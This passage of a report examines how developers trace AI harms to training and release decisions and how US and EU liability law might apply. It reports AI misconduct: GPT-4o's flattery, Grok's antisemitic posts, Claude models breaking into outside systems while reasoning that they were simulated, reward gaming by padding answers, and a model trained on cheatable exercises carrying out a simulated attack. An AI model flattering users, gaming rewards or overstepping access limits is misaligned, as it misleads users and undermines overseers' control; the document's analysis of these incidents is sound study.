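The flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-documented case of a developer tracing a fault to its own training and release decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

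#### The update and its tests

OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. It usually tested many small changes separately, combined them into one model and evaluated that model. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

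The combined model generally did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations of behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered malicious users and questions on subjects such as suicide and health. None of the release tests measured flattery. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't made that research part of the release process.

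Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour explicitly discouraged it.

#### The release and the reversal

OpenAI therefore had to decide whether a few testers' impressions outweighed good scores and satisfied users. It released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. On 2 May it wrote that releasing the update had been "the wrong call".

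#### Which links OpenAI tested

The account is unusually candid, but its parts have very different support.

| Link | Support in OpenAI's account |
|---|---|
| The update made GPT-4o more flattering | Observation after release, and a return to the previous version; no measured rates |
| The thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal contributed | OpenAI's judgment that it "likely" amplified the shift |
| The changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had held flattery in check | OpenAI's judgment, offered as a belief |
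| ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse | Seen in some cases; no evidence of a broad effect |
| The release tests missed the problem | OpenAI's description of its tests and their results |
| Testers had doubts before the release | OpenAI's summary of what they reported; no original notes |

OpenAI's explanation of the cause, which it called an "early assessment", is mostly judgment. A full test of the three changes it named would need eight versions of the model, one for each combination, and OpenAI doesn't report having trained them. Testing the changes one at a time before release, as OpenAI normally did, couldn't have revealed a problem that appeared only when they were combined.

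The evidence about the release decision is stronger, because OpenAI admits facts that count against it. A user who had acted on the model's bad advice could use the company's own words to show that it released the model despite doubts people had raised. To prove that the thumbs signal caused the advice, the user would still need the missing experiment on that signal's effect.

### xAI's account of Grok

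In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks on the social network X. xAI's explanation was almost the reverse of OpenAI's. It traced the posts to a software update that had added outdated instructions to the chatbot, and said the update was "independent of the underlying language model that powers @grok" (quoted by Wccftech).

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces much of the statement. The update was live for 16 hours. To find the harmful wording, xAI ran "ablations", removing parts of the instructions and checking what changed. It singled out three passages, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to write engaging, humanlike replies.

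xAI thus claimed more experimental support for its account of the immediate trigger than OpenAI did. But the statement, as Engadget reproduces it, gives no failure rates, and removing lines from a prompt can't rule out the underlying model as a contributing cause. If removing three lines stops the posts, those lines were necessary, but the model may have been too, since an instruction to be engaging doesn't by itself produce praise for Hitler. xAI could have tested this by giving the same lines to other companies' models and to earlier versions of Grok.

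In a post dated 12 July, which Maginative reproduces, Musk wrote that several hours of work on Grok's instructions had not solved the problem, and blamed "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, published before the apology, quotes an earlier company statement that also mentioned finding places "where training could be improved". In the same article, Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, said that a change in training was a more likely explanation than a system prompt, but he had no access to the training data and said it was hard to be sure.

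Both may have been partly right. The prompt could explain why the posts began that week, and the training could explain why the prompt had such an extreme effect. xAI trained the model, wrote the instructions and ran the chatbot, so it was accountable either way. If a different company had built the chatbot on xAI's model, the phrase "independent of the underlying language model" would have shifted the blame to that company, which would have had good reason to ask for the test results supporting the claim.

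### An explanation that Anthropic withdrew

A developer's first account can also be wrong. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but another company had misconfigured the test environment and left it online. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models repeatedly wrote in their reasoning that the systems were simulated.

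In September, Anthropic retracted that reading. Its researchers had used a form of counterfactual replay, restarting the models from points in the recorded incidents and editing the evidence they saw. For Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements.

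Tracing this behaviour back to training was harder. Anthropic found examples of the same biased reasoning in its training runs, but they didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training exercises weren't directly rewarding it. The company found no single root cause.

Anthropic ran an experiment to test one possible cause, training exercises that reward cheating. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes training a model on 80 real exercises that the company had identified as open to cheating. In a simplified simulation of the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face, this model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight other Claude models, including Mythos 5, never did. Rewarding cheating can evidently produce this kind of behaviour. But since Mythos 5 never did so in the simulation, the experiment doesn't show that flawed exercises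 caused Mythos 5's own incident.

### Who can check a developer's account

Outsiders could have repeated very little of this work. Even in the o3 study, which had many authors from outside OpenAI, an OpenAI employee did most of the training. A user can tell that a chatbot flatters people, but can't read what the testers wrote or retrain the model with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal removed.

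Preparing for outside review can improve a company's own work. Anthropic's original search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed an incident from January 2026. The company found it while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then extended the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

According to The Decoder, METR has asked for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, to establish which models were involved, under what conditions and with which safeguards active. Its agreement with Anthropic on these incidents ran for an initial eight weeks and could be extended. Anthropic promised wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and allowed its employees to share confidential information with the investigators.

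An evaluator's right to investigate is less useful if the company controls what the evaluator may publish. METR's reviews of Anthropic in autumn 2026 had noticeably different terms.

| Review | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over publication | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks from misaligned models, 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could veto the review or redact any part | No redactions; minor changes after Anthropic's comments |
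| Risks from automated research, 5 November | A private version of the risk report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information | METR described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions |
| How far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, 5 November | Extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

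In their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say that they began work before Anthropic announced broader access for evaluators. Under the terms of the November reviews, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on them. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators partly disagreed with Anthropic. They accepted that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

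The redactions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) show a drawback of this arrangement. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers learn that important evidence is missing, which is much better than not knowing, but they can't judge that evidence for themselves.

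These reviews dealt with large-scale dangers rather than one person's injury, but they show that a developer can let outsiders see its internal records without publishing them. An evaluator working for a court would need more access than METR had in October, including the relevant checkpoints, the reward settings and the right to request new training runs. The patient's side should also be able to question the evaluator about redacted evidence, under a confidentiality order if necessary. Otherwise the developer could still choose which facts the patient can challenge.

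### From a cause to a fault

Even if the experiments convince everyone that the brevity reward made the model omit allergies, the developer may still have acted reasonably. A finding of fault, in negligence or under another standard, generally requires evidence that the developer knew or could have known of the risk and had a workable alternative.

#### A known or knowable risk

Dates decide much of this. Imagine these entries in the upstream developer's records:

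- 3 March: the training team adds a reward for short answers.
- 20 March: a tester reports that the model loses details from long conversations.
- 24 March: the team finds that a checkpoint from before the change loses fewer details, but users like its answers slightly less.
- 2 April: a manager approves the newer model for release.

The tester's report shows that someone at the company knew of the weakness 13 days before the release. If the tester had written it on 20 April, it would show only that the company learned of the weakness after the release, though the company might then have had to warn its customers. The investigator should also find out whether the manager saw the report.

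If there is no such report, the question is whether an ordinary test of the time would have found the weakness. At an omission rate of 3%, a test with 200 conversations that mention an allergy would have had a 1 − 0.97²⁰⁰ = 99.8% chance of producing at least one omission. Someone would still have had to think of that test among the thousands possible for a model with thousands of uses, and an injury makes the relevant test seem more obvious than it was beforehand.

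General warnings are weaker evidence than specific ones. The GPT-4o testers' remark that something felt off gave OpenAI a reason to look further, but no indication of what to look for. The staff discussions of sycophancy are stronger evidence because staff had identified the risk. Anthropic's records might contain something more specific still. The company says that its automated monitors flagged some flawed training exercises and that human reviewers wrongly dismissed the flags. If one of those exercises caused a harm, the flag would be a dated warning about the cause itself. The reviewers' defence would depend partly on how often the monitors had raised false alarms.

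#### A workable alternative

An alternative must have been available at the time, and it must be one that would have reduced the harm without making something else worse. For GPT-4o, the obvious alternative was to keep the previous version in service while testers looked into their doubts. OpenAI clearly could have done this, since it later restored that version in about a day. Training the update without users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is a less certain alternative, because OpenAI reported no test showing that this would have prevented the flattery.

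A developer can also discard some of a model's training. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to an imaginary "reviewer" and padding its answers with caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from three days earlier, changed the exercises and resumed training. This shows that a leading developer can accept losing three days' work to fix a problem it spots quickly, but a fault found after months of training would take far more work to undo.

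In the invented chronology, the checkpoint from before 3 March is the natural alternative. The expert for the patient should run it on the patient's recorded visit and several hundred others, and count all serious errors, not just missing allergies. If it kept the allergies but invented more drug names, the developer would have a reasonable defence. If it did no worse on anything that matters to patients, the 24 March entry would be the most damaging document in the case, because it shows that the developer knew of a safer version and chose one that users liked slightly more.

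## Claims against the model's developer in the United States

Proof that the upstream developer knew of a safer version helps the patient only if the law attaches a consequence to the developer's choice not to use it. The United States has no federal statute covering injuries from AI in general, so she would rely mainly on state tort law, under which people sue for injuries. Her lawyer would probably bring two claims, negligence and product liability. To prove negligence, she must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Product liability requires proof that it sold something defective, and in some versions of the claim the developer can be liable however careful it was.

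An injured person does not need a contract with the developer to sue it. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court let a driver sue the maker of a car he had bought from a dealer. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, treats the case as the beginning of manufacturers' liability to people who never dealt with them. A wheel that Buick had bought from another company had failed. The court held Buick responsible for inspecting the wheel and left open whether an injured person could also sue the wheel's maker. Courts have since allowed such suits on certain conditions, and the developer of a base model is in much the same position as the wheel maker.

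### Negligence

The patient must prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused her injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury.

Duty is usually the easiest part of the claim to establish when the injury is physical. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), a suit over a chatbot and a teenager's suicide, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised the state's rule that anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk of harm has a duty to reduce it if they are in a position to control that risk. A developer that sells to makers of medical apps can foresee that an allergy missing from a patient summary might hurt somebody. It could dispute control, because the app maker writes the prompt and the clinic decides whether doctors check the summaries, but only the developer controls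 the training and release of the base model.

In the invented chronology, the patient would try to prove breach with the tester's report of 20 March and the safer checkpoint that the company passed over.

Causation is harder to prove, because the careless part of the developer's conduct must have caused the injury. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives the example of a developer that carelessly skips a safety test. The injured person must show that the test would have changed something, perhaps by leading the developer to delay the release or add a safeguard. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that AI models are too opaque for injured people to prove this, and that developers should therefore be liable without proof of fault.

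Ramakrishnan replies that judges already relax the requirement when it would defeat a whole class of reasonable claims. If a company failed to give a warning, for instance, many courts presume that people would have followed it. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court went further, saying that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. The patient could argue that releasing a model trained to be brief was negligent because such a model leaves out details, and that it left out hers.

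Experiments can supply some of the proof directly. A civil claimant generally has to show that something is more likely true than not. In the invented retraining test, allergies went missing from 3.0% of summaries with the brevity reward and 1.2% without it. If the reward prevented no other omissions, its share of them is

(3.0 − 1.2) / 3.0 = 60%,

which is more than half. Had the rate without the reward been 1.6%, the share would have been 47%, and the average alone wouldn't have been enough. The patient would then need evidence about her own visit, such as replays of it.

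### Product liability

A product liability claim requires a product that the defendant sold or otherwise distributed commercially, a defect in it, and an injury that the defect caused. American courts recognise three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's specification, such as a crack in a bottle. A manufacturing defect would be unusual in a model because every copy is the same, but accidentally releasing the wrong checkpoint might qualify. A design defect affects every copy. A warning defect is a failure to tell people about a risk that isn't obvious.

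Most courts now judge designs by weighing risks against benefits, according to Sharkey. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law that courts may follow or ignore, would also require the injured person to identify a reasonable alternative design, but few states have adopted that requirement. California's standard jury instruction, which Ramakrishnan reproduces, favors claimants more. Once the claimant proves that the design was a substantial factor in the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In the penicillin case, the developer would have to justify rejecting the safer checkpoint for the sake of brevity, which would be harder because it found that users liked the safer answers only slightly less.

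In failure-to-warn claims, courts in many states let a supplier warn a knowledgeable buyer instead of the final user, if the supplier can reasonably rely on the buyer to act on the warning or pass it on. A clear warning to the app maker about long conversations might protect the developer. If the developer gave no warning, the patient would have to show that the app maker would have acted on one, perhaps by testing long conversations or choosing another model.

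#### Whether a model is a product

The developer can also argue that it provides a service, to which strict product liability generally doesn't apply, or that the harm came from information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, people became severely ill after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms, and a federal appeals court rejected their product liability claim because the book's contents were "pure thought and expression". Yet courts have treated aeronautical charts as products. Sharkey thinks these distinctions make little sense for AI and would ask instead whether a company mass-produces something that exposes many people to the same danger. By that test, a base model that thousands of companies use looks like a product, while a model fine-tuned to imitate one law firm's work looks more like a service.

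The law remains unsettled on what counts as a product. In litigation over social media, a federal court in California treated some features of the platforms as products, but a state court there refused to treat the platforms themselves as products. A model developer that sells access through an API has a better argument than most that it sells a service, because its customers never receive a copy of the model.

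### The component-parts rule

Section 5 of the Restatement's volume on product liability covers companies that supply parts. A supplier is liable if the part itself was defective and the defect caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the finished product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm. A company that supplied a sound part and did not help design the product isn't liable just because someone else used the part badly.

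If replays show that the unmodified base model drops allergies and comparable models don't, the patient can argue that the part was defective. This is harder to argue for the invented note-taking app, whose base model listed false medications in 1.0% of notes. The finished app did so in 3.0%, mostly because fine-tuning and the prompt interacted. If rival models also had a rate of about 1%, the base model probably wouldn't count as defective on its own. A patient could then hold its developer liable only by showing that the developer had helped to design the combination.

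In *Bearint v. Johnson Controls* (2006), a federal court in Florida found that a company hadn't substantially participated in integrating its seats into a car, even though it had designed them with the carmaker, Saturn. The court observed that most components are designed to work inside some finished product.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The best-known attempt to apply this rule to a language model ended without a trial. In April 2023, at age 14, Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI, an app in which people talk to chatbots that play characters. He grew attached to one based on *Game of Thrones* and died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google.

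#### The allegations about Google

Google neither made nor sold the app. Garcia's case against Google depended on the history of the model. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out that history as she alleged it. The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, developed a conversational model named LaMDA while working at Google. In 2021 they asked to release it to the public, and Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had raised concerns that users might read too much meaning into the model's words. Google still encouraged the two men to stay and keep developing the technology.

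They left that November to found Character Technologies, which launched its app about a year later. Garcia alleged that the model behind it "was invented and initially built at Google". In May 2023 Google began supplying the company with cloud computing and specialised chips in return for a note it could convert into shares. In August 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought the founders back and gave it a licence to Character Technologies' model. The deal is little evidence of what Google had contributed to the app Sewell used, because it came after his death and transferred technology to Google.

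#### The ruling

In May 2025 the court let nearly all of the claims continue, including the claim that Google was a component manufacturer. The court said Garcia had failed to allege that Google supplied a part if she meant only that the app used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had published. But she also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips. The court held that these allegations, if true, would support a finding that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. Garcia alleged that the defect was the model's humanlike manner, which led her son to take the chatbot's words too seriously.

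The court also let Garcia proceed with a claim that Google had aided and abetted wrongdoing by Character Technologies. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of the wrong, not just carelessness about warning signs, and substantial help in committing it. Garcia relied on Google's internal research into the dangers of its models to show knowledge. On substantial help, the court contrasted Google's tailored services with the ordinary accounts Twitter had provided to terrorists, which the Supreme Court had considered in an earlier case.

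The court treated the app as a product for product liability claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations. So the patient would want to attribute the missing allergy to a training choice, while the developer would describe it as a mistake in a piece of text.

The defendants argued that the chatbot's output was speech that users had a constitutional right to receive. The court agreed that they could assert users' rights but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. It drew on Justice Barrett's question in another case about whether anyone makes an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to a language model. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the court's position plainly wrong because speech means stringing words together. It also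 objects that nobody can discuss an app's design without discussing its output. According to *Challenges for Foundation Model Liability and Regulatory Regimes* (2025), legal scholars disagree about how far constitutional protection extends to models and their output.

#### What the court did not decide

The court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so it assumed that the plaintiff's factual allegations were true and considered whether they made a plausible claim. Nobody had yet proved that Google built any part of the app. *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, 2025) describes Google's substantial participation almost as a finding, although the court had only accepted it as a plausible allegation. A Google spokesperson told Law360 that the company "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*).

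Evidence could have considerably affected the claims against Google. The post on Eric Goldman's blog notes that Google or Character Technologies may have fixed the problems that worried Google's staff in 2021, which would undermine the claim that Google knew the later app was defective. Comparing the models' weights might also have shown whether the app's first model descended from LaMDA. If it did not, Garcia would have needed to prove that Google contributed in some other way.

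FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. A higher court therefore had no easy opportunity to review the ruling before the parties settled.

#### The settlement

A filing on 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The parties didn't publish the terms, and the filings contain no admission of liability (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI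 agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*).

The case shows that a claim against a model's supplier can survive an early challenge. It doesn't establish whether Google was liable or how much, if anything, it paid. One trial court's ruling doesn't bind other courts, though lawyers can cite it.

### API suppliers, partners and publishers of open weights

The effect of the component rule depends on how the developer supplies the model. The rule is narrower than the outcome feared in the post on Eric Goldman's blog, which is that *Garcia* could make every company that supplies a model strictly liable for any harm from any app built on it.

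| Supplier | If the model itself is defective | If only the combination is defective | Weak point in the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company selling access through an API | Potentially liable | Probably not liable for standard access and documentation | Whether the company sells a product or a service |
| Partner that helps build the app | Potentially liable | Potentially liable if its role in the design was substantial | Who made which design decision |
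| Publisher of open weights | Potentially liable if the release was commercial | Usually not liable, because it took no part | Whether the app contains the model |

A company that gives thousands of customers the same API and the same instructions has less to do with any one app than the seat maker had with Saturn's car. Its position changes if its engineers write the app maker's prompt, choose the fine-tuning examples or decide what to test. An app maker that wants to share responsibility later therefore has reason to keep its emails with those engineers. Hosting a customer's fine-tuning falls in between, and *Garcia* offers limited guidance on it because Google allegedly provided computing services and was also where the model originated.

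*Garcia*'s distinction between published technology and a supplied part also matters for open models. A developer that only publishes a paper on a training method hasn't supplied a component, but published weights can end up inside the finished app. Ramakrishnan argues that product liability still almost certainly wouldn't apply to a release without a commercial motive. If the developer gave the model away to gain a business advantage, whether product liability applies is arguable. Negligence could apply either way, unless a court made an exception for policy reasons.

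Open release also makes it harder to prove which model caused an injury. An API supplier's logs can confirm that its model produced a particular answer, but an injured person may struggle to show which open model an app contained. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer could therefore benefit from choosing the riskier form of release. In a negligence case, though, a jury can count that choice against the developer.

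### Choices that other people made later

The developer in the penicillin case would point to the app maker's word limit, the clinic's failure to have summaries checked and the second doctor's prescription. Later choices like these usually end an earlier company's liability only if that company couldn't reasonably have foreseen them. It is quite foreseeable that busy doctors will rely on summaries, especially if the developer advertised its model for clinical work. It is much less foreseeable that someone will use a model built for marketing copy to store medical records.

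The developer can also argue in its defence that the model itself was changed. Strict liability under the older Restatement, which Florida follows, applies to a product that reaches its user without substantial change, and the app maker's fine-tuning may well count as a substantial change. But if the unmodified base model makes the same omissions on replay, the patient can answer that the defect was there before the fine-tuning.

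Sharkey would sometimes hold developers responsible even for dangers that others add. In *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), manufacturers had supplied equipment such as turbines without asbestos, and others later added asbestos parts. The Supreme Court held that the manufacturers could have a duty to warn. By analogy, Sharkey suggests, the maker of an image generator might have to warn people or build safeguards once it learns that users are fine-tuning the model on images of child sexual abuse. But *DeVries* was a maritime case, and the duty arose only where the product required the added part. An image generator works without such fine-tuning, so the analogy is weaker on that requirement than on the maker's knowledge of the danger.

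#### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for content that someone else provided. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that courts have rejected this defence for chatbots, which generate their own text. An upstream developer might still argue that the app maker's prompt and hospital notes were the real source of a harmful answer. This argument seems weak if the base model contributed to the answer, because the statute counts anyone responsible even "in part" for creating content as a provider of it.

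#### California's AB 316

AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. It therefore applies to the upstream developer, the app maker and the clinic.

AB 316 stops a defendant from blaming the software, but the defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability and present evidence that another company was at fault.

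### Cases in which the developer runs the app

In many of the prominent suits, one company both trained the model and ran the application, so the component problem doesn't arise. In August 2025, California parents whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide filed *Raine v. OpenAI*. They claim that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach". OpenAI denies responsibility. In its answer, it said that it had thoroughly tested GPT-4o before release, including on users' mental health, and that the boy had a pre-existing mental illness.

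Those arguments concern breach and causation, and a ruling on either could help or hurt a later claimant against an upstream developer. But the Raine family doesn't have to show which company's training, prompt or filter caused an answer, because OpenAI was responsible for all of them. The patient in the penicillin case would have to separate the base model's contribution from the app maker's before a similar ruling would help her much.

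The same is true of Florida's suit against OpenAI. On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue the company, alleging that ChatGPT is a dangerous product that contributed to mass shootings and suicides. Stan counted more than 20 suits pending against OpenAI at the time. Linking a chatbot to a shooting raises a difficult question of causation, because the shooter's own choice is a more serious intervening act than a doctor's reliance on a medical summary.

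The three Tennessee teenagers' claim against Stability AI is closer to the subject of this report. They must prove both that the app was derived from Stability AI's models and that the company is responsible for what those models could do. A decision in that case could give clearer guidance on open models than *Garcia* does.

### Negligence or product liability

#### Ramakrishnan's proposals

Ramakrishnan thinks negligence should be the main basis for claims against developers, partly because it applies to more situations. Product liability requires a sale or similar commercial distribution, so it wouldn't normally cover a model stolen from a careless developer, or one that injures an outsider while a company uses it internally. Negligence also lets a jury consider a model's benefits to people other than its buyers, which developers might neglect under strict liability.

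Another objection is that product liability directs jurors to the finished design and possible alternatives, even though training produces many of a model's behaviors without anyone designing them. If the developer's real mistake was skipping a test, asking about an "alternative design" addresses that mistake only indirectly. This problem doesn't arise in every case. In the penicillin case, the rejected checkpoint is a fairly concrete alternative.

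Ramakrishnan would also change negligence law in two ways. The first change deals with injuries that the law now mostly leaves uncompensated, such as purely financial losses. If a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, for example, the customer may have no claim against the developer. Ramakrishnan would give developers a duty to take care not to release agents whose behaviour would be an intentional tort or a crime if a person did it.

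The other change is a malfunction rule. If a model clearly violates reasonable expectations of safety, such as by encouraging a child to commit suicide, the jury could infer from that behaviour alone that the developer was careless. The injured person wouldn't need the developer's internal records or an expert on its training methods to reach a jury. Ramakrishnan expects that many of these claimants could find evidence of carelessness anyway, but searching for it is expensive and reduces what they can get in a settlement. A stronger version of the rule would make the developer prove that it had been careful.

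The rule would help less when several companies shaped the model. A missing allergy shows that something in the app went wrong, but the fault could lie in the hospital notes or the word limit. A court should probably require evidence that the base model malfunctioned before inferring that its developer was careless. A replay can sometimes provide that evidence. The patient would also have to prove that the developer's carelessness caused her injury, though judges tend to be more lenient about causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong.

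#### The case for product liability

Sharkey sees the focus on the finished product as an advantage. An injured person can test an app far more easily than she can find out how its developer worked. Product liability developed partly because judges recognised that people hurt by mass-produced goods couldn't inspect the factory. Sharkey also argues that lawsuits reveal new information about risks and encourage developers to keep monitoring their models after release, as they do with drug makers.

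Sharkey cites the California Supreme Court's reasoning that a component supplier may be best placed to make a product safe, or may be the only company in the supply chain that an injured person can realistically sue. The second reason could matter a great deal if the app maker is a small company with no money. Product liability and negligence also differ less than their names suggest, because weighing a design's risks against its benefits is close to judging whether the developer was reasonable. Ramakrishnan accepts that product liability may be justified for some AI models, in addition to negligence.

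#### Factors for the whole chain

An article in the *Journal of Tort Law*, *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), draws on the law of component suppliers to propose factors for deciding which companies should be liable:

- the relative expertise of the companies
- the stage at which a safety measure would be most efficient
- the context in which someone deployed the system
- whether a supplier should have foreseen the particular use and risk
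- how far each company contributed to the harmful result.

These factors support different conclusions in the penicillin case. The upstream developer knew most about the brevity reward and could have fixed it once for every customer. The app maker knew more about medicine and could have cheaply tested for omitted allergies. Foreseeability would depend on whether the developer knew that its customers were building medical tools. A court can use these factors to ask sensible questions, but a developer would still struggle to predict the outcome before release.

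### Developers' warnings as evidence

Developers' public statements may make it easier to prove that some risks were foreseeable. In November 2026, four nonprofits asked a California court to stop several leading developers from continuing what they call unlawful business practices. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes company leaders' warnings at length, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future with AI goes "really, really badly". It also cites recent incidents, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents and a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police.

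Because the nonprofits want an injunction, they don't have to trace one person's injury to one model, but the statute does require private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the challenged practice. The nonprofits' evidence would mainly help individual claimants whose harms resemble the ones it describes. A chief executive's fear of catastrophe doesn't show that the company foresaw that an allergy would be omitted, but reports of agents breaking into websites would be much more useful to someone whose website was later broken into the same way.

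VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, expect company lawyers to press for less candour, because warnings can show that a developer knew of a danger and sold the product anyway. That can expose the developer to punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss in order to punish. Developers will answer that they gave warnings because they took safety seriously, and a jury might well agree if the developers also acted on those warnings.

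Ramakrishnan has the same concern about internal testing and concludes that liability can't replace regulation that requires developers to investigate risks. A developer that never tests long conversations won't have a damaging report like the one from 20 March.

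## Claims under European product liability law

A developer that never tests its model gains less from its ignorance in the European Union, where product liability doesn't depend on whether the maker was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires an injured person to prove that a product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. The directive explicitly covers software, replacing a 1985 directive that left it unclear whether software was a product.

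Directive (EU) 2024/2853 covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. The original text gave the date as 9 December, which would have left products launched on that day outside both directives. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed the mistake in May. A developer whose model reached the market in early 2026 might argue that the 1985 rules apply to its model, even if the product containing it is new.

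### Where the directive is already law

A directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states had to pass by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from that summer, lists only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia as finished. Twelve other countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

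Germany has since joined the first group. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that the German parliament passed its law on 8 October and published it on 27 October. In Austria, the justice ministry had only a draft, and the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. Other countries may have finished since the summer. According to CMS's *Transposition Time*, Northern Ireland must also adopt the rules, although it is outside the EU.

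If a country misses the deadline for putting the directive into national law, an injured person there generally can't enforce it against a private company. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but this may not give the person the same protection.

### An invented case

Suppose a company sells a home health monitor that measures blood pressure and answers spoken questions about the readings. The monitor gets its answers from another company's language model through an API. The monitor maker wrote the system prompt instructing the model to encourage people to take their medicines on time.

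A 74-year-old man gets a very low reading of 84 over 48 and asks the monitor whether he should still take his blood pressure tablet. The monitor's answer is yes. He takes the tablet, faints on the stairs and breaks his hip.

The monitor is plainly a product. Under Article 4, a component is any item, "tangible or intangible", that is part of a product or connected to it. Components include "related services", meaning digital services without which the product couldn't perform one of its functions. The recitals, the introductory paragraphs that courts use to interpret the articles, give voice assistants and some health monitoring services as examples. The man's monitor couldn't answer questions without the language model, so the model fits the description of a related service well.

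#### Whether a bare model counts

The case is less clear for a model that the monitor maker downloads as a file of weights. The recitals mention AI systems but not AI models, and the AI Act distinguishes between the two. The recitals also exclude information from the definition of a product, including "the mere source code of software". A developer could argue that weights are only numbers and do nothing until someone else's program runs them.

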